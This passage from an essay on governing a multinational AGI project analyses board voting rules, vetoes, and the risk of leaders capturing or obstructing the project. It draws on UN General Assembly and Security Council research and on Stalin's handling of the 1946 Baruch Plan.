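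Their results imply that the chance of casting the decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, much faster than it would in proportion to the square root. If forecasters expect a tie among 100 million voters, with a standard error of three percentage points, the chance is about 1 in 7.5 million. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated an average chance of 1 in 60 million for the 2008 US presidential election. But in a proof quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the chance cannot be much below 1 in *n* when a single-level election has *n* voters and its result is not a foregone conclusion. His only assumption about voting patterns is that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak.

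Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, defend the coin-flip model against a similar attack by Max Albert. They say the model measures the power people get from the rules alone, before anything is known about their opinions. With 20 voters, there are 184,756 ways to split ten against ten and only one way for everybody to vote yes, so without further information it would be irrational to treat an even split and a unanimous yes as equally likely. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which is also formal and does not guarantee equal results.

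This is a good defence of using the model to compare constitutions, but it does not make 0.00008 a realistic estimate of anyone's influence. The model isn't needed to measure the ruler's power at home, because he decides his country's vote whatever anyone else wants. Better estimates of a citizen's influence widen the gap between ruler and citizen from thousands of times to millions.

But individual citizens may be the wrong unit of comparison. Few countries would hold a referendum on an amendment to a model spec. Citizens would mostly vote for governments, based on many other issues, and the government would instruct the delegate. One voter hardly ever changes the result, but a majority can replace the government. A personalist ruler's subjects have no comparable power, even if they all disagree with him. The number of institutions that share control of the vote also matters, and that comparison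 is less favourable to democracies.

### When a yes vote needs two institutions

Suppose the delegate from each of the three democracies on the five-seat board may vote yes only if both the executive and the legislature agree, and must otherwise vote no. The two autocrats need nobody's consent.

Under unanimity, three executives, three legislatures and two autocrats can now each block a proposal. If all eight decided by coin flip, a proposal would pass one time in 256, compared with one in 32 when each country had a single decision-maker. If deadlock were the only concern, there would be more reason to object to the democracies' constitutions than to the autocrats' seats.

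The count exaggerates how much deadlock to expect from democracies. Parliamentary governments usually control a majority in the legislature, so its consent is often a formality. As veto-player theory predicts, an institution with the same preferences as the executive adds no obstacle. The coin-flip figures are more accurate for a president who faces a hostile congress.

Under simple majority, a legislature can still stop its own country from voting yes, but it can no longer stop the board. If three yes votes are needed and each of the eight actors independently says yes or no with equal probability, an autocrat decides the board's vote 28 percent of the time and an elected executive only 17 percent. The executive's figure is lower because the legislature says no half the time, and the executive's yes then has no effect. The legislature's check gives a democracy more people with a veto under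 unanimity, but under majority rule it makes the democracy's leader weaker than an autocrat.

These results depend on whether the delegate votes no, follows the executive or abstains when the two institutions disagree. An abstention blocks a proposal if the board requires every member to vote yes, but not if it requires only that nobody vote no. The standard models leave out abstentions, although Napel notes that they matter in practice on the UN Security Council.

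| What the delegate does when executive and legislature disagree | Who can block a unanimous decision alone | Total | Autocrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes no | Every executive, legislature and autocrat | 8 | 2 |
| Follows the executive | Every executive and autocrat | 5 | 2 |
| Abstains, and abstentions do not block | The autocrats | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, a democracy can still block a proposal, but only if its executive and legislature both oppose it. The only two people with a personal veto are then autocrats. An apparently minor rule about abstentions can raise the autocrats' share of personal vetoes from a quarter to all of them.

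What a veto can do also depends on the board's default. Anyone with a veto can keep a deployment going if it continues until the board votes to stop it, or end it if it stops unless the board renews its approval. The same ruler would endanger safety in the first case and might block useful technology in the second.

Counting vetoes also leaves out whether an actor can secure a yes vote. Within his own country, a ruler has a power to prevent and a power to initiate of 1 each, because he can turn the national vote either way. An elected executive who needs the legislature's agreement also has a power to prevent of 1, but a power to initiate of only 1/3. The country does not vote yes in three of the four combinations of their decisions, and the executive can reverse only the one in which the legislature has agreed. The ruler can therefore guarantee a yes vote in a bargain, but the executive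 cannot do so without the legislature.

A ruler's veto differs from a legislature's in three other ways, though an elected executive's veto is sometimes closer to the ruler's.

- **Secrecy.** A legislature usually refuses in a recorded vote after a debate, so the other members know who objected and can respond to the reasons. A ruler can give his instruction in private. An elected executive may be able to do the same.
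- **Reversibility.** A ruler can change his mind in a minute, but nobody can change the instruction for him. A legislature is slower, yet supporters of the proposal can win over a few members and bring it back for another vote.
- **Removal.** Voters can dismiss an executive or legislators who block something popular, but no regular procedure exists for replacing a personalist ruler.

A veto is also worth money to outsiders. Abizadeh and Vetta imagine an outsider who would gain an amount *f* if a proposal passed and who knows nothing about the members' opinions. Under unanimity on a five-seat board, he has to buy all five votes and can afford up to *f*/5 for each. With eight vetoes, he has to buy eight actors' consent and can pay each at most *f*/8. An outsider who wants the proposal to fail needs to buy only one veto, and he will choose the cheapest. Selectorate theory suggests that this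 would belong to an autocrat with few supporters to reward. If three votes are enough to pass the proposal, he needs three no votes to block it, so a single bribe may achieve nothing.

### Capture and obstruction

Besides blocking decisions, a bad leader might use a seat to join with others and take over the project, for instance by having the board make the AI loyal to them. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that involving several governments makes this less likely, using what they call a very simplified model. They assume that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian aims at any one time. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all their leaders have such aims is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 20 percent for one country and 0.16 percent for four.

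If an autocracy replaces one of the four democracies and its leader is certain to have authoritarian aims, the risk rises fivefold, but only to 0.8 percent (1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The autocrat still needs all three elected leaders to join him.

A unanimity rule makes capture very unlikely, but it lets almost any leader with authoritarian aims block a decision. In the model, the chance that at least one of the four democracies has such a leader is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If an autocrat holds one of the four seats, the chance is 100 percent.

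In the formula, *n* is the number of countries that must cooperate, which may be smaller than the number of members. On a board of five democracies that needs three votes, any of ten groups of three could capture the project. The formula gives a 0.8 percent chance that a given three leaders all have authoritarian aims, but the chance that at least three of the five do is 5.8 percent. The next table shows the calculation for each voting rule, again assuming that autocrats are certain to have such aims.

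| Votes needed | Five democracies: capture | Five democracies: obstruction | Three democracies and two autocracies: capture | Three democracies and two autocracies: obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 0.8% | 100% |

"Obstruction" here means that leaders with authoritarian aims hold enough seats to block a decision, though they may not block every one.

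A simple majority rule removes the dictators' vetoes, but on the mixed board it lets the two autocrats take control with only one ally. The chance that at least one of the three elected leaders shares their aims is 49 percent. Requiring a fourth vote reduces the risk of capture to 10 percent, but it also lets the two autocrats block any decision together.

These percentages rest on a guess of 20 percent, which MacAskill and Hadshar introduce with "let's say" and don't support with data. If the true figure is 10 percent, the chance of capture by four elected leaders falls to 0.01 percent and the chance of obstruction to 34 percent. If it is 30 percent, they rise to 0.8 percent and 76 percent. The risk of capture is far more sensitive to the assumption than the risk of obstruction, which is substantial in all three cases.

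Independence is the more doubtful assumption. The leaders' risks might have a common cause, such as a worldwide recession or a political movement that spreads across borders. Suppose that one time in ten, such a cause makes either all four leaders authoritarian or none of them. Each leader still has a 20 percent chance of being authoritarian overall, but the chance that all four are rises from 0.16 to 2.1 percent, about 13 times as high. If a common cause always determined their aims, that chance would be 20 percent, and having four governments would be no safer than having one. In the one-in-ten case, the chance of obstruction would fall slightly, from 59 to 55 percent, because authoritarian leaders would more often hold office at the same time.

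There are reasons to expect some correlation. Gelman and colleagues note that swings in opinion can be international as well as national. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home. He suggests that if control of national governments also meant control of a project with global power, citizens might start to vote with that in mind. The democracies could then become something like a single electorate, with a single point of failure.

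Capture is also harder than this simplified analysis suggests, because leaders with authoritarian aims do not necessarily want the same thing. Each may want the AI to obey only himself, so they would have to agree on how to share control and trust each other to keep the agreement. An elected leader might also need his legislature's consent to vote for such a plan, but he could obstruct without it. The need for domestic approval therefore protects against capture much better than against obstruction.

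Obstruction and capture also differ in how long they last. The model describes one moment, but the project might run through several elections in each country. Obstruction can end when a leader leaves office or changes his mind, while capture may be permanent, because a group that controls far superior AI could prevent anyone from removing it. A small chance of capture could therefore outweigh a large chance of obstruction, unless the obstructed decision was urgent.

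Hadshar borrows a distinction from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes between "exploitation costs", which members bear when others outvote them, and "decision costs", which come from needing more members to agree. A stricter voting rule lowers exploitation costs but raises decision costs. Forethought raises both concerns in arguing against a project led by the United Nations, which it expects to make more concessions to authoritarian countries and to be more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

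A board can use different rules for different decisions. It could require near-unanimity to change whom the AI obeys, because capture is the greater danger there, and let a few members order a halt, because delay is the greater danger in that case. A dictator could then vote to halt a deployment but could not block a halt that others ordered. He could block a needed correction to the rules on whom the AI obeys only if another member voted with him. On the mixed board the other autocrat might do so, so it is important that those rules are sound when the board first adopts them.

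## What United Nations records show about rulers, votes and the gains from a seat

The calculations about voting rules were based on the assumption that an autocrat alone decides how his country votes. Outsiders can rarely watch a ruler instruct his delegate, so political scientists have looked for indirect evidence in United Nations records. Some have checked whether a country's votes in the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, change when a new leader takes power. Others have studied whether holding one of the Security Council's ten temporary seats benefits a country's ruler and harms its people.

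### Votes after a change of leader

The General Assembly votes on many of the same questions every year, so its records can show when a country changes its position. If the theories of delegation are right, a country's votes should shift most when a new leader relies on different supporters than the last one did.

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, tested this on 165 countries between 1946 and 2008, a total of 7,049 country-years. They estimated each country's position from its votes and measured how far that position moved from one year to the next, regardless of direction. They used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries such as Cuba and Canada could not distort the result.

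A leader's support base is the set of groups in society on which he or she depends. When a leader with a different base took over in a non-democracy, the country's yearly movement was about 40 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. (The coefficient was 0.335 on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.335 is about 1.40.) In democracies the increase was about 7 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

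The result depends heavily on how the researchers coded support bases. They recorded no change of base when a new leader came from the same ruling party or dynasty as the old one. China's passage from Mao Zedong to Deng Xiaoping counts as continuity, as does King Abdullah's succession to King Fahd in Saudi Arabia in 2005. If Chinese or Saudi votes shifted after such a succession, the researchers would not have attributed the shift to the new leader, so the study offers little evidence about two of the autocracies that matter most for an AGI board.

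For the same reason, the study cannot test whether party regimes vote more steadily than personalist ones. Its coding assumes that a party's interests survive a change of leader, which is what would need to be tested. Because of this coding, many of the changes the study counts in non-democracies probably came with a coup, a revolution or the collapse of a regime, when much else changes besides the person who instructs the delegate.

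The finding also leaves unclear whether the votes reflect the leader's views or his supporters' interests. Suppose a general overthrows a president and brings his officers, business allies and people from his home region into power. If the country's votes then shift, the general may have imposed his own views, or he may be serving people who could remove him. Mattes and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they encourage researchers to look less at leaders and more at the groups they answer to. If they are right, many autocratic seats belong to a small circle of supporters rather than to one man. In a personalist regime, however, the leader and his supporters usually lose power together, so it is hard to separate their influence in a study of this kind.

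Democracies change leaders in 21 percent of years, compared with 11 percent for non-democracies. Over a decade, the other members of a board could expect about two new leaders from each democracy and one from each autocracy. If every new leader brought a new support base, the average extra movement per year would be about 1.5 percent in democracies (0.21 × 7) and 4.4 percent in non-democracies (0.11 × 40). But many new leaders keep the old base, and this may be especially common in autocracies with strong parties or ruling families. So only a minority of autocracies may change course, but those may change a great deal.

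### Toward the United States, or away from it

Mattes and colleagues measured how far a country moved but not in which direction. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, measured how closely countries aligned with the United States. Alastair Smith helped originate selectorate theory, which predicts that a ruler with few supporters will represent those supporters' particular interests abroad. As the theory suggests, he found that a change of leader realigned a country more often where the winning coalition was small, and that countries with large coalitions shifted more moderately.

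After a change of leader in a small-coalition regime, the country's votes also tended to drift toward a neutral position. Some of this may be mechanical, because a country at one extreme can only move toward the middle. Even so, when a dictator falls, other members of a shared board may find his country easier to persuade if it used to oppose them, and less dependable if it used to support them.

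Dreher and Jensen (2009), in *Country or leader?*, separated votes that the United States regarded as "key" from all the others. They reasoned that ordinary votes reflect a government's preferences, while key votes also reflect its external position, including its relations with the United States. After a change of leader, countries became more likely to side with the United States on key votes, but their other votes hardly changed. New leaders therefore seem to have differed from their predecessors more in their willingness to accommodate a powerful country than in their convictions.

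This can be consistent with the finding of Mattes and colleagues, who attribute shifts in voting to the interests leaders represent, because the two studies measure different things. If half of all new leaders move their countries toward the United States on ordinary votes and the other half move equally far away, average agreement with the United States stays the same even if the average movement is large. Dreher and Jensen also examined political change in general, which includes many new leaders who inherit their predecessor's supporters.

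If Dreher and Jensen's result also held for an AGI board, the months after a change of leader would be a good time to reopen a blocked decision. The new ruler might have no firm view on the model spec and be eager for good relations with the project's largest investor.

### Why democracies usually hold their course

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the research from Assembly votes to military alliances, economic sanctions and trade. The data covered countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018, according to *Book Talk* (2023), an interview with Mattes. Foreign policy change was more likely in all four areas when a leader with different supporters came to power, although for sanctions the pattern appeared only after the researchers left out the United States, which keeps its sanctions unusually steady. Democracies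 changed less than non-democracies in alliances, sanctions and Assembly voting. In trade, both kinds of government changed course under such a leader.

Mattes gives two reasons why democracies are steady. One is that legislatures, courts and officials can stop or slow a leader who wants a new policy. For example, when Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines, he announced a move away from the United States and toward China. This mostly didn't happen, partly because the American alliance was so ingrained in the country's bureaucracy.

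The other reason is that leaders who need many supporters tend to share some of them with their successors. Two successive presidents who each need 55 percent of the same electorate must share at least 10 percent of it, while two juntas that each need 5 percent of the population may share no supporters at all. For a similar reason, Mattes expected little change of policy when Germany changed chancellor in 2021, because the Social Democrats, who led the new coalition, had also belonged to the old one.

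The Assembly results help separate these two reasons. Mattes describes an Assembly vote as an executive decision, while an alliance often needs the legislature's approval. Democracies are steadier in the Assembly too, even though a president or minister can change a vote there by sending a new instruction. Constraint alone should not produce that advantage, so overlapping support probably accounts for part of the difference. This is reassuring about an AGI board on which executives would instruct delegates without asking anyone.

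The trade results are less reassuring, because new supporters bring new trade policies in democracies too. Mattes chose the four areas partly because they differ in how much people at home care about them. Assembly votes attract little attention, and most Assembly resolutions are recommendations that no state has to obey, while trade creates obvious winners and losers. A decision to release an AI system that could replace most human work would resemble an Assembly vote in who gives the instruction, but it would matter to voters more as trade does. An elected government's vote on it might change with each election.

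### American votes under successive presidents

The United States has recently voted less like the average democracy in these studies. In *International political alignment during the Trump presidency*, which covers Assembly votes from 1949 to 2019, Mosler and Potrafke (2020) found that Western allies' agreement with the United States was 7.2 percentage points lower under Donald Trump than under earlier presidents. The drop was especially large on resolutions about the Middle East. *Stability or Change?*, a University of Gothenburg study of 169 states between 2009 and 2024, found that agreement fell under Trump and rose again under Joe Biden among both Western and non-Western states. A quarrel within the Western alliance therefore cannot fully explain the change.

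When two countries vote together less often, either or both may have changed position. To see which countries had moved, the researcher who maintains a widely used database of countries' voting positions checked who changed their vote on the same resolution from one year to the next, and reported the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. Most countries changed very little in 2025. The United States switched its vote on 12 resolutions, its most in any year, compared with 4 in 2018, during Trump's first term. Argentina, under Javier Milei, was the only other country that stood out.

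One of the American reversals came within five weeks of the change of president. Fortune (2025) reported that on 24 February 2025 the United States split from its European allies on three UN resolutions about the war in Ukraine and refused to blame Russia for the invasion. In the General Assembly, it voted with Russia.

The presidents of the United States and Argentina can both redirect their diplomats without waiting for a legislature. Two countries cannot overturn an average across dozens of democracies and several decades, but they show how far individual democracies can depart from it. Mattes foresaw the possibility in her interview, more than a year before the American reversals. She thought Trump's first term had been more conventional than people assumed, noting that the country had stayed in NATO and that Congress had stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. But she warned that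 polarisation could remove the moderate voters who pull successive leaders toward similar policies, and that each side might start undoing the other's work just to undo it. Weakening legislatures and courts would remove the remaining constraints.

An AGI board would therefore be unwise to assume that a member's vote will be stable just because the member holds elections. The board's treaty might last through five or more American presidential terms, and a reversal on a binding vote would harm the other members far more than a reversal on a recommendation.

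### What a temporary seat is worth

The Security Council is more like an AGI board than the Assembly is, because its decisions can bind all UN members. Five of its fifteen members have permanent seats and vetoes. The other ten serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A substantive resolution needs nine votes and no veto to pass.

An elected member therefore has little formal power. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, cite a calculation that gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the Council's total voting power and each elected member less than 0.2 percent. If the price of a vote were proportional to this power, an elected member's vote would be worth almost nothing.

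Kuziemko and Werker looked for payments by comparing the aid that developing countries received while they were on the Council with what they received at other times. Their data cover 1946 to 2001 for American aid and begin in 1960 for UN aid. On average, American aid rose by 59 percent during a term. UN aid rose by 8 percent, but this was not statistically significant.

Three explanations for the aid seemed possible. The United States might have been paying for votes. A seat might have drawn attention to a poor country's needs. Or the country might have won both the seat and the aid because it was becoming more prominent for some other reason. Kuziemko and Werker used two features of the Council to choose between these explanations.

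- **Importance.** They ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the most newsworthy third, they received nearly 170 percent more. Countries plan their candidacies years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so the difference is largely luck.
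- **Timing.** Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, stayed high during the term and then fell back almost immediately. A lasting rise in prominence or awareness would not have ended so promptly.

The typical developing country could expect a modest additional $16 million from the United States, or $45 million in an important year. UN aid also increased in important years, most clearly at UNICEF, the children's agency, which Americans had led since 1947. So the United States could pay for votes through an organisation it influenced as well as from its own budget.

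Some of these estimates are fragile. The 59 percent figure is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and the increase for important years falls to about 110 percent when the calculation also accounts for national income, which removes over a quarter of the observations. But the general finding has held up well. To test whether the original results could be a statistical accident, Reynolds and Winters (2016), in *Foreign aid funnel?*, gave countries fictitious Council terms at other plausible dates and checked how often these produced effects as strong as the real ones. Their reanalysis largely confirmed a later set of findings about aid to Council members.

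None of this proves that the aid changed a vote. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and that governments usually bring a resolution forward only once they know it will pass. Their evidence shows that a government with good information about the Council thought its members worth paying.

Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, give a reason why it might. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need four others. Earlier research also suggests that a unanimous or nearly unanimous resolution wins more support from the public and from foreign governments, so a yes vote can be valuable even when it doesn't affect whether the resolution passes. The measures of voting power in the previous section leave this out. On an AGI board, a large member might pay for a unanimous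 vote to deploy a system, even under majority rule, because unanimity would make the deployment look legitimate to the rest of the world.

### Who gains inside the country

A ruler who controls his country's seat can keep much of what it earns. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) tests whether the population benefits. Aid normally goes to countries with problems, so differences between recipients and other countries may come from those problems rather than from the aid. The paper treats Council membership as a natural experiment because members get more aid for a reason unrelated to their needs.

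Over the four years after a country's election to the Council, its income per person grew by 5.2 percent on average, compared with 8.7 percent for countries that were not on it. Members' incomes still grew, and the "contraction" reported in the abstract is the difference of 3.5 percentage points between the two groups. Members' scores on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.004, while other countries' scores rose by 0.016. Members' restrictions on the press, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, increased by 3.1 points relative to other countries'.

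Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then matched each member with the four non-members most similar in population, income and level of democracy. The table shows the differences after four years.

| Difference between members and similar non-members | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | +0.7 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |
| Democracy score, 0 to 1 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.06 |
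| Press restrictions, 0 to 100 | −0.2 (not significant) | +5.8 |

They use selectorate theory to explain the contrast. A ruler who depends on a few supporters can reward them with outside money and no longer needs a productive population to tax. He can then restrict the press and public meetings to make it harder for his opponents to organise, even though this damages the economy. An elected leader with the same money still has to satisfy millions of voters.

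The contrast between regimes is less secure than the table suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith ran three sets of regressions as a check. The effect of a seat on four-year growth differed between democracies and non-democracies in the expected direction, but the difference was at best weakly significant. They also did not find that members moved significantly closer to the United States in their Assembly votes, so if money bought votes, it seems to have done so only in the Council.

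*Trading Favors?* summarises research by Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård. The 2022 summary, from Misum, a centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that World Bank projects shift during a Council term toward regions that share the leader's ethnicity. A country's total aid would not reveal this favouritism, and people in the favoured regions do benefit from it. The finding fits the idea that a leader spends the gains from a seat on his own supporters, although they may be far more numerous than his inner circle.

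### Whether aid does the damage

Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, accepted that Council members did worse but rejected aid as the explanation. They looked at members whose aid had not risen during their term. If aid caused the harm, these countries should have escaped it, but they also did badly, and the harm was again much greater in non-democracies.

Bashir and Lim proposed two other explanations. A government with a seat may worry less about international punishment and so feel freer to adopt harmful policies. Or the selection of members may be biased in a way researchers have missed, so that countries already heading for trouble are more likely to win seats. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own data contain a hint of this second explanation. They found population to be the only robust predictor of election, but countries whose democracy had declined over the previous four years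 were also more likely to win a seat. They set this result aside because it came mainly from African countries, which usually take turns holding seats.

In their reply, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) argued that aid was only one form of "easy money", meaning any revenue a leader can obtain without taxing his people, and that a country whose aid does not rise may receive loans instead. Aid to Nigeria, an example Bashir and Lim had cited, fell after the country's election to the Council in 1977, but its foreign debt rose from 4 percent of national income in 1976 to 20 percent in 1981. More generally, they estimated that Council membership added about 7 percent of national income to a country's foreign debt over four years, and that members who received more aid borrowed less.

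They also objected that Bashir and Lim had measured aid as a percentage change. An increase from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as 100 percent, although it is trivial to any government, while an increase from 20 to 30 percent of a government's revenue counts as only 50 percent. A country that received nothing before its election is left out altogether, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. Such countries matter to the argument because about 18 percent of developing countries outside the Council received no American aid, compared with about 9 percent of those elected to it.

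The criticism of the measure is convincing, and the debt figures are evidence that loans can replace aid. But the broader reply makes the theory harder to refute. If loans can explain harm that occurs without extra aid, then trade concessions or some other unrecorded favour could explain harm that occurs without extra loans. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge that membership might cause harm in some way that nobody has yet discovered.

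A ruler with few supporters benefits from a seat whether it brings money or protection from punishment, so the choice between those two explanations makes little difference to whose power the seat increases. The seat itself would have done nothing for him only if the explanation were a bias in selection.

### Protection from enemies

Smith and Vreeland later asked whether a seat also makes a country safer. They studied militarised disputes from 1951 to 2014, ranging from threats of force to war. Among pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 25 miles of each other across water, a country outside the Council had nearly a 6 percent chance each year of being on the side that started a dispute, compared with about 3.5 percent during a Council term. The chance of being the target fell from nearly 6 percent to between 3 and 4 percent.

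They attribute the fall in attacks to powerful friends. A neighbour hesitates to attack a country whose vote the United States or another major power may soon want. These friends also don't want to be drawn into a war, and they can withdraw aid from a member that starts one. In 1958, for example, Chile built a lighthouse on Snipe, a disputed islet near the tip of South America. Argentina destroyed it but then let the matter rest. Argentina was standing for election to the Council that October. It served in 1959 and 1960, Chile served in the following two years, and neither started a dispute with the other in those four years.

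Countries also became more peaceful when they merely had a good chance of election, and the effect was much stronger in poor countries. In one of Smith and Vreeland's models, as a country's chance of winning a seat rose from zero to 15 percent, its probability of a dispute in a given year fell from 0.24 to 0.04 if it was poor and from 0.26 to 0.17 if it was rich. Poor autocracies were the most restrained, as one would expect if their rulers stood to gain most from the money.

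Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Other countries prefer to elect peaceful members, so a country may be on the Council because it has avoided disputes. Smith and Vreeland adjusted for each country's estimated chance of election and still found fewer disputes among members, but they do not claim a precise causal estimate.

Their findings complicate both sides of the earlier debate. Fewer attacks from abroad are a public good, so even in an autocracy some of the gains from a seat reach the population. Members also start fewer disputes, though they might be expected to start more if a seat freed governments from the fear of punishment, as Bashir and Lim suggested. A ruler may still feel freer to mistreat his own citizens, since the powerful friends who restrain him abroad may care less about what he does at home.

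### From the Council to a permanent board

A seat on an AGI board would differ from an elected Council seat, mostly in ways that make it more valuable. Council members stop receiving extra aid when they leave the Council. A permanent member of an AGI board could expect payment for as long as the project lasted, and its ruler could plan around it. A large power that fails to win over one elected Council member can turn to another, because it needs only some of their votes. If the AGI board required unanimity, no other member's vote could replace an autocrat's, so he could demand a much higher price.

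The likely members would also be richer than the countries in these studies. Kuziemko and Werker's main sample leaves out high-income countries, including Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. An additional $45 million from Washington would mean little to a Gulf monarchy, and development aid could not plausibly buy China's vote. Smith and Vreeland's comparison of rich and poor countries also suggests that wealthy governments respond less to such incentives. Any inducement would have to take another form, such as advanced chips, early access to the system or a security guarantee. The Council studies make it plausible that states would trade votes for such things, but they don't show how much states would want in return.

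The Assembly studies also cannot show how a ruler would use a vote that bound his own country. He may let his foreign ministry handle a recommendation about a distant conflict, and his successor may change the country's vote to please new supporters or an old adversary. If a binding vote decided whom an AGI obeys, he would have reason to instruct his delegate himself. His supporters would have just as much reason to want a say, since a system that obeyed only him could make them unnecessary. No vote in the UN records had such stakes for the people around a ruler, so the records cannot show which of these pressures would prevail.

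The effects at home may depend on how a project distributes its income. If it paid profits directly to member governments, the profits would be easy money in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's sense, like oil revenue. They would be far larger than any aid to a Council member, and they would not stop after two years as that aid does. In a democracy the parliament would normally decide how to spend the money, but a ruler with no such parliament could use it to pay his supporters and police.

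## Autocratic seats in practice: Soviet, Russian and Chinese votes

Diplomatic cables sometimes show who gave a particular voting instruction, which voting statistics cannot do. Historians have cables between Stalin and his diplomats about Soviet positions at the United Nations, and in 2011 a Russian president said publicly that he had decided a vote himself. Researchers can use cases like these to test whether one person instructs the delegates and whether they obey. For China's recent votes, scholars rely mostly on the structure of the Communist Party and on what officials tell outsiders.

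### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent for a joint AGI project is an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented it to the twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. A new Atomic Development Authority would have controlled nuclear production, research and technical information, with inspectors to monitor compliance. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on the majority.

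Baruch also wanted to restrict the great powers' veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of them could protect itself. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister to his government, quotes Baruch as saying that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy, but that it must not protect countries that broke a promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. His plan therefore allowed no veto over either the authority's ordinary decisions or punishment.

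Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, reported from Moscow that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had replied on 19 June with a different treaty, which would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any stocks. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. He opposed any attempt to weaken the veto and later said that Moscow could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, its office of scientific information.

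Most of the relevant cables in Stalin's personal files are from the last three months of the year, so they show more about how he managed the negotiations than about the first refusal. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, follows the exchange between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 27 October Molotov sent Stalin a four-point proposal for a speech to the General Assembly. On 7 November he reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not mentioning international control, and suggested a fifth point calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved it two days later, commenting only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate from inspection of atomic energy. In December he told Molotov which wording to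 insist on in an American draft on disarmament, and advised against adding new clauses because he expected them to fail.

Molotov usually made proposals, which Stalin approved or amended. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, may have influenced them both. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet atomic project, complaining that the delegation's "passive defense" made the Soviet Union appear to oppose all verification. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Holloway presumes this was no coincidence. Stalin was therefore not in the complete informational vacuum that Egorov and Sonin would lead one to expect, although the advice had to reach him through two of his closest subordinates.

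In December Baruch pressed for a decision. Gromyko asked for more time, perhaps to consult Moscow, but Baruch demanded agreement within three days, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands objected to this inflexibility. On 30 December the commission approved a report that included the ban on vetoes over punishment. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *1946*, a newspaper dispatch from the meeting (Kihss, 1946). Poland's government depended heavily on Moscow, so Stalin may in effect have controlled two of the twelve votes.

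No member had a veto in the commission, so Gromyko could not have stopped the report there. He did not need to, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Council asked the commission for a second report in March 1947 and never adopted the plan.

Historians disagree about whether the dispute over the veto sank the plan, largely because they don't agree on what Stalin would have accepted instead. Nuremberg Media attributes the failure to the voting rule. If the Americans could win every important vote, the Soviet Union would have been handing its nuclear laboratories to a body its main rival controlled, which no government would readily do. Gromyko's repeated objections support this view.

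But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons either. This recollection is late, but it fits a private remark made at the time. Another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow was not interested in the proposals. OSTI's history describes the six months of talks after July as a debate in name only, in which neither side showed any willingness to move.

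Nobody offered Stalin the same plan with the veto intact, so we don't know whether he would have accepted it. The timing of the bomb programme makes it more likely that he would still have refused. If so, a different voting rule would have changed his arguments but not the outcome, because he could keep his own programme by staying outside the authority. Even if he had joined, the other members could not have enforced a punishment against the Soviet Union without risking war. A ruler with a strong AGI programme would have similar protection, whatever the board's rules allowed.

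### An empty seat in 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Security Council because Nationalist China still held the Chinese seat after the communists had won the civil war. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Two days later the Council backed military help for the South.

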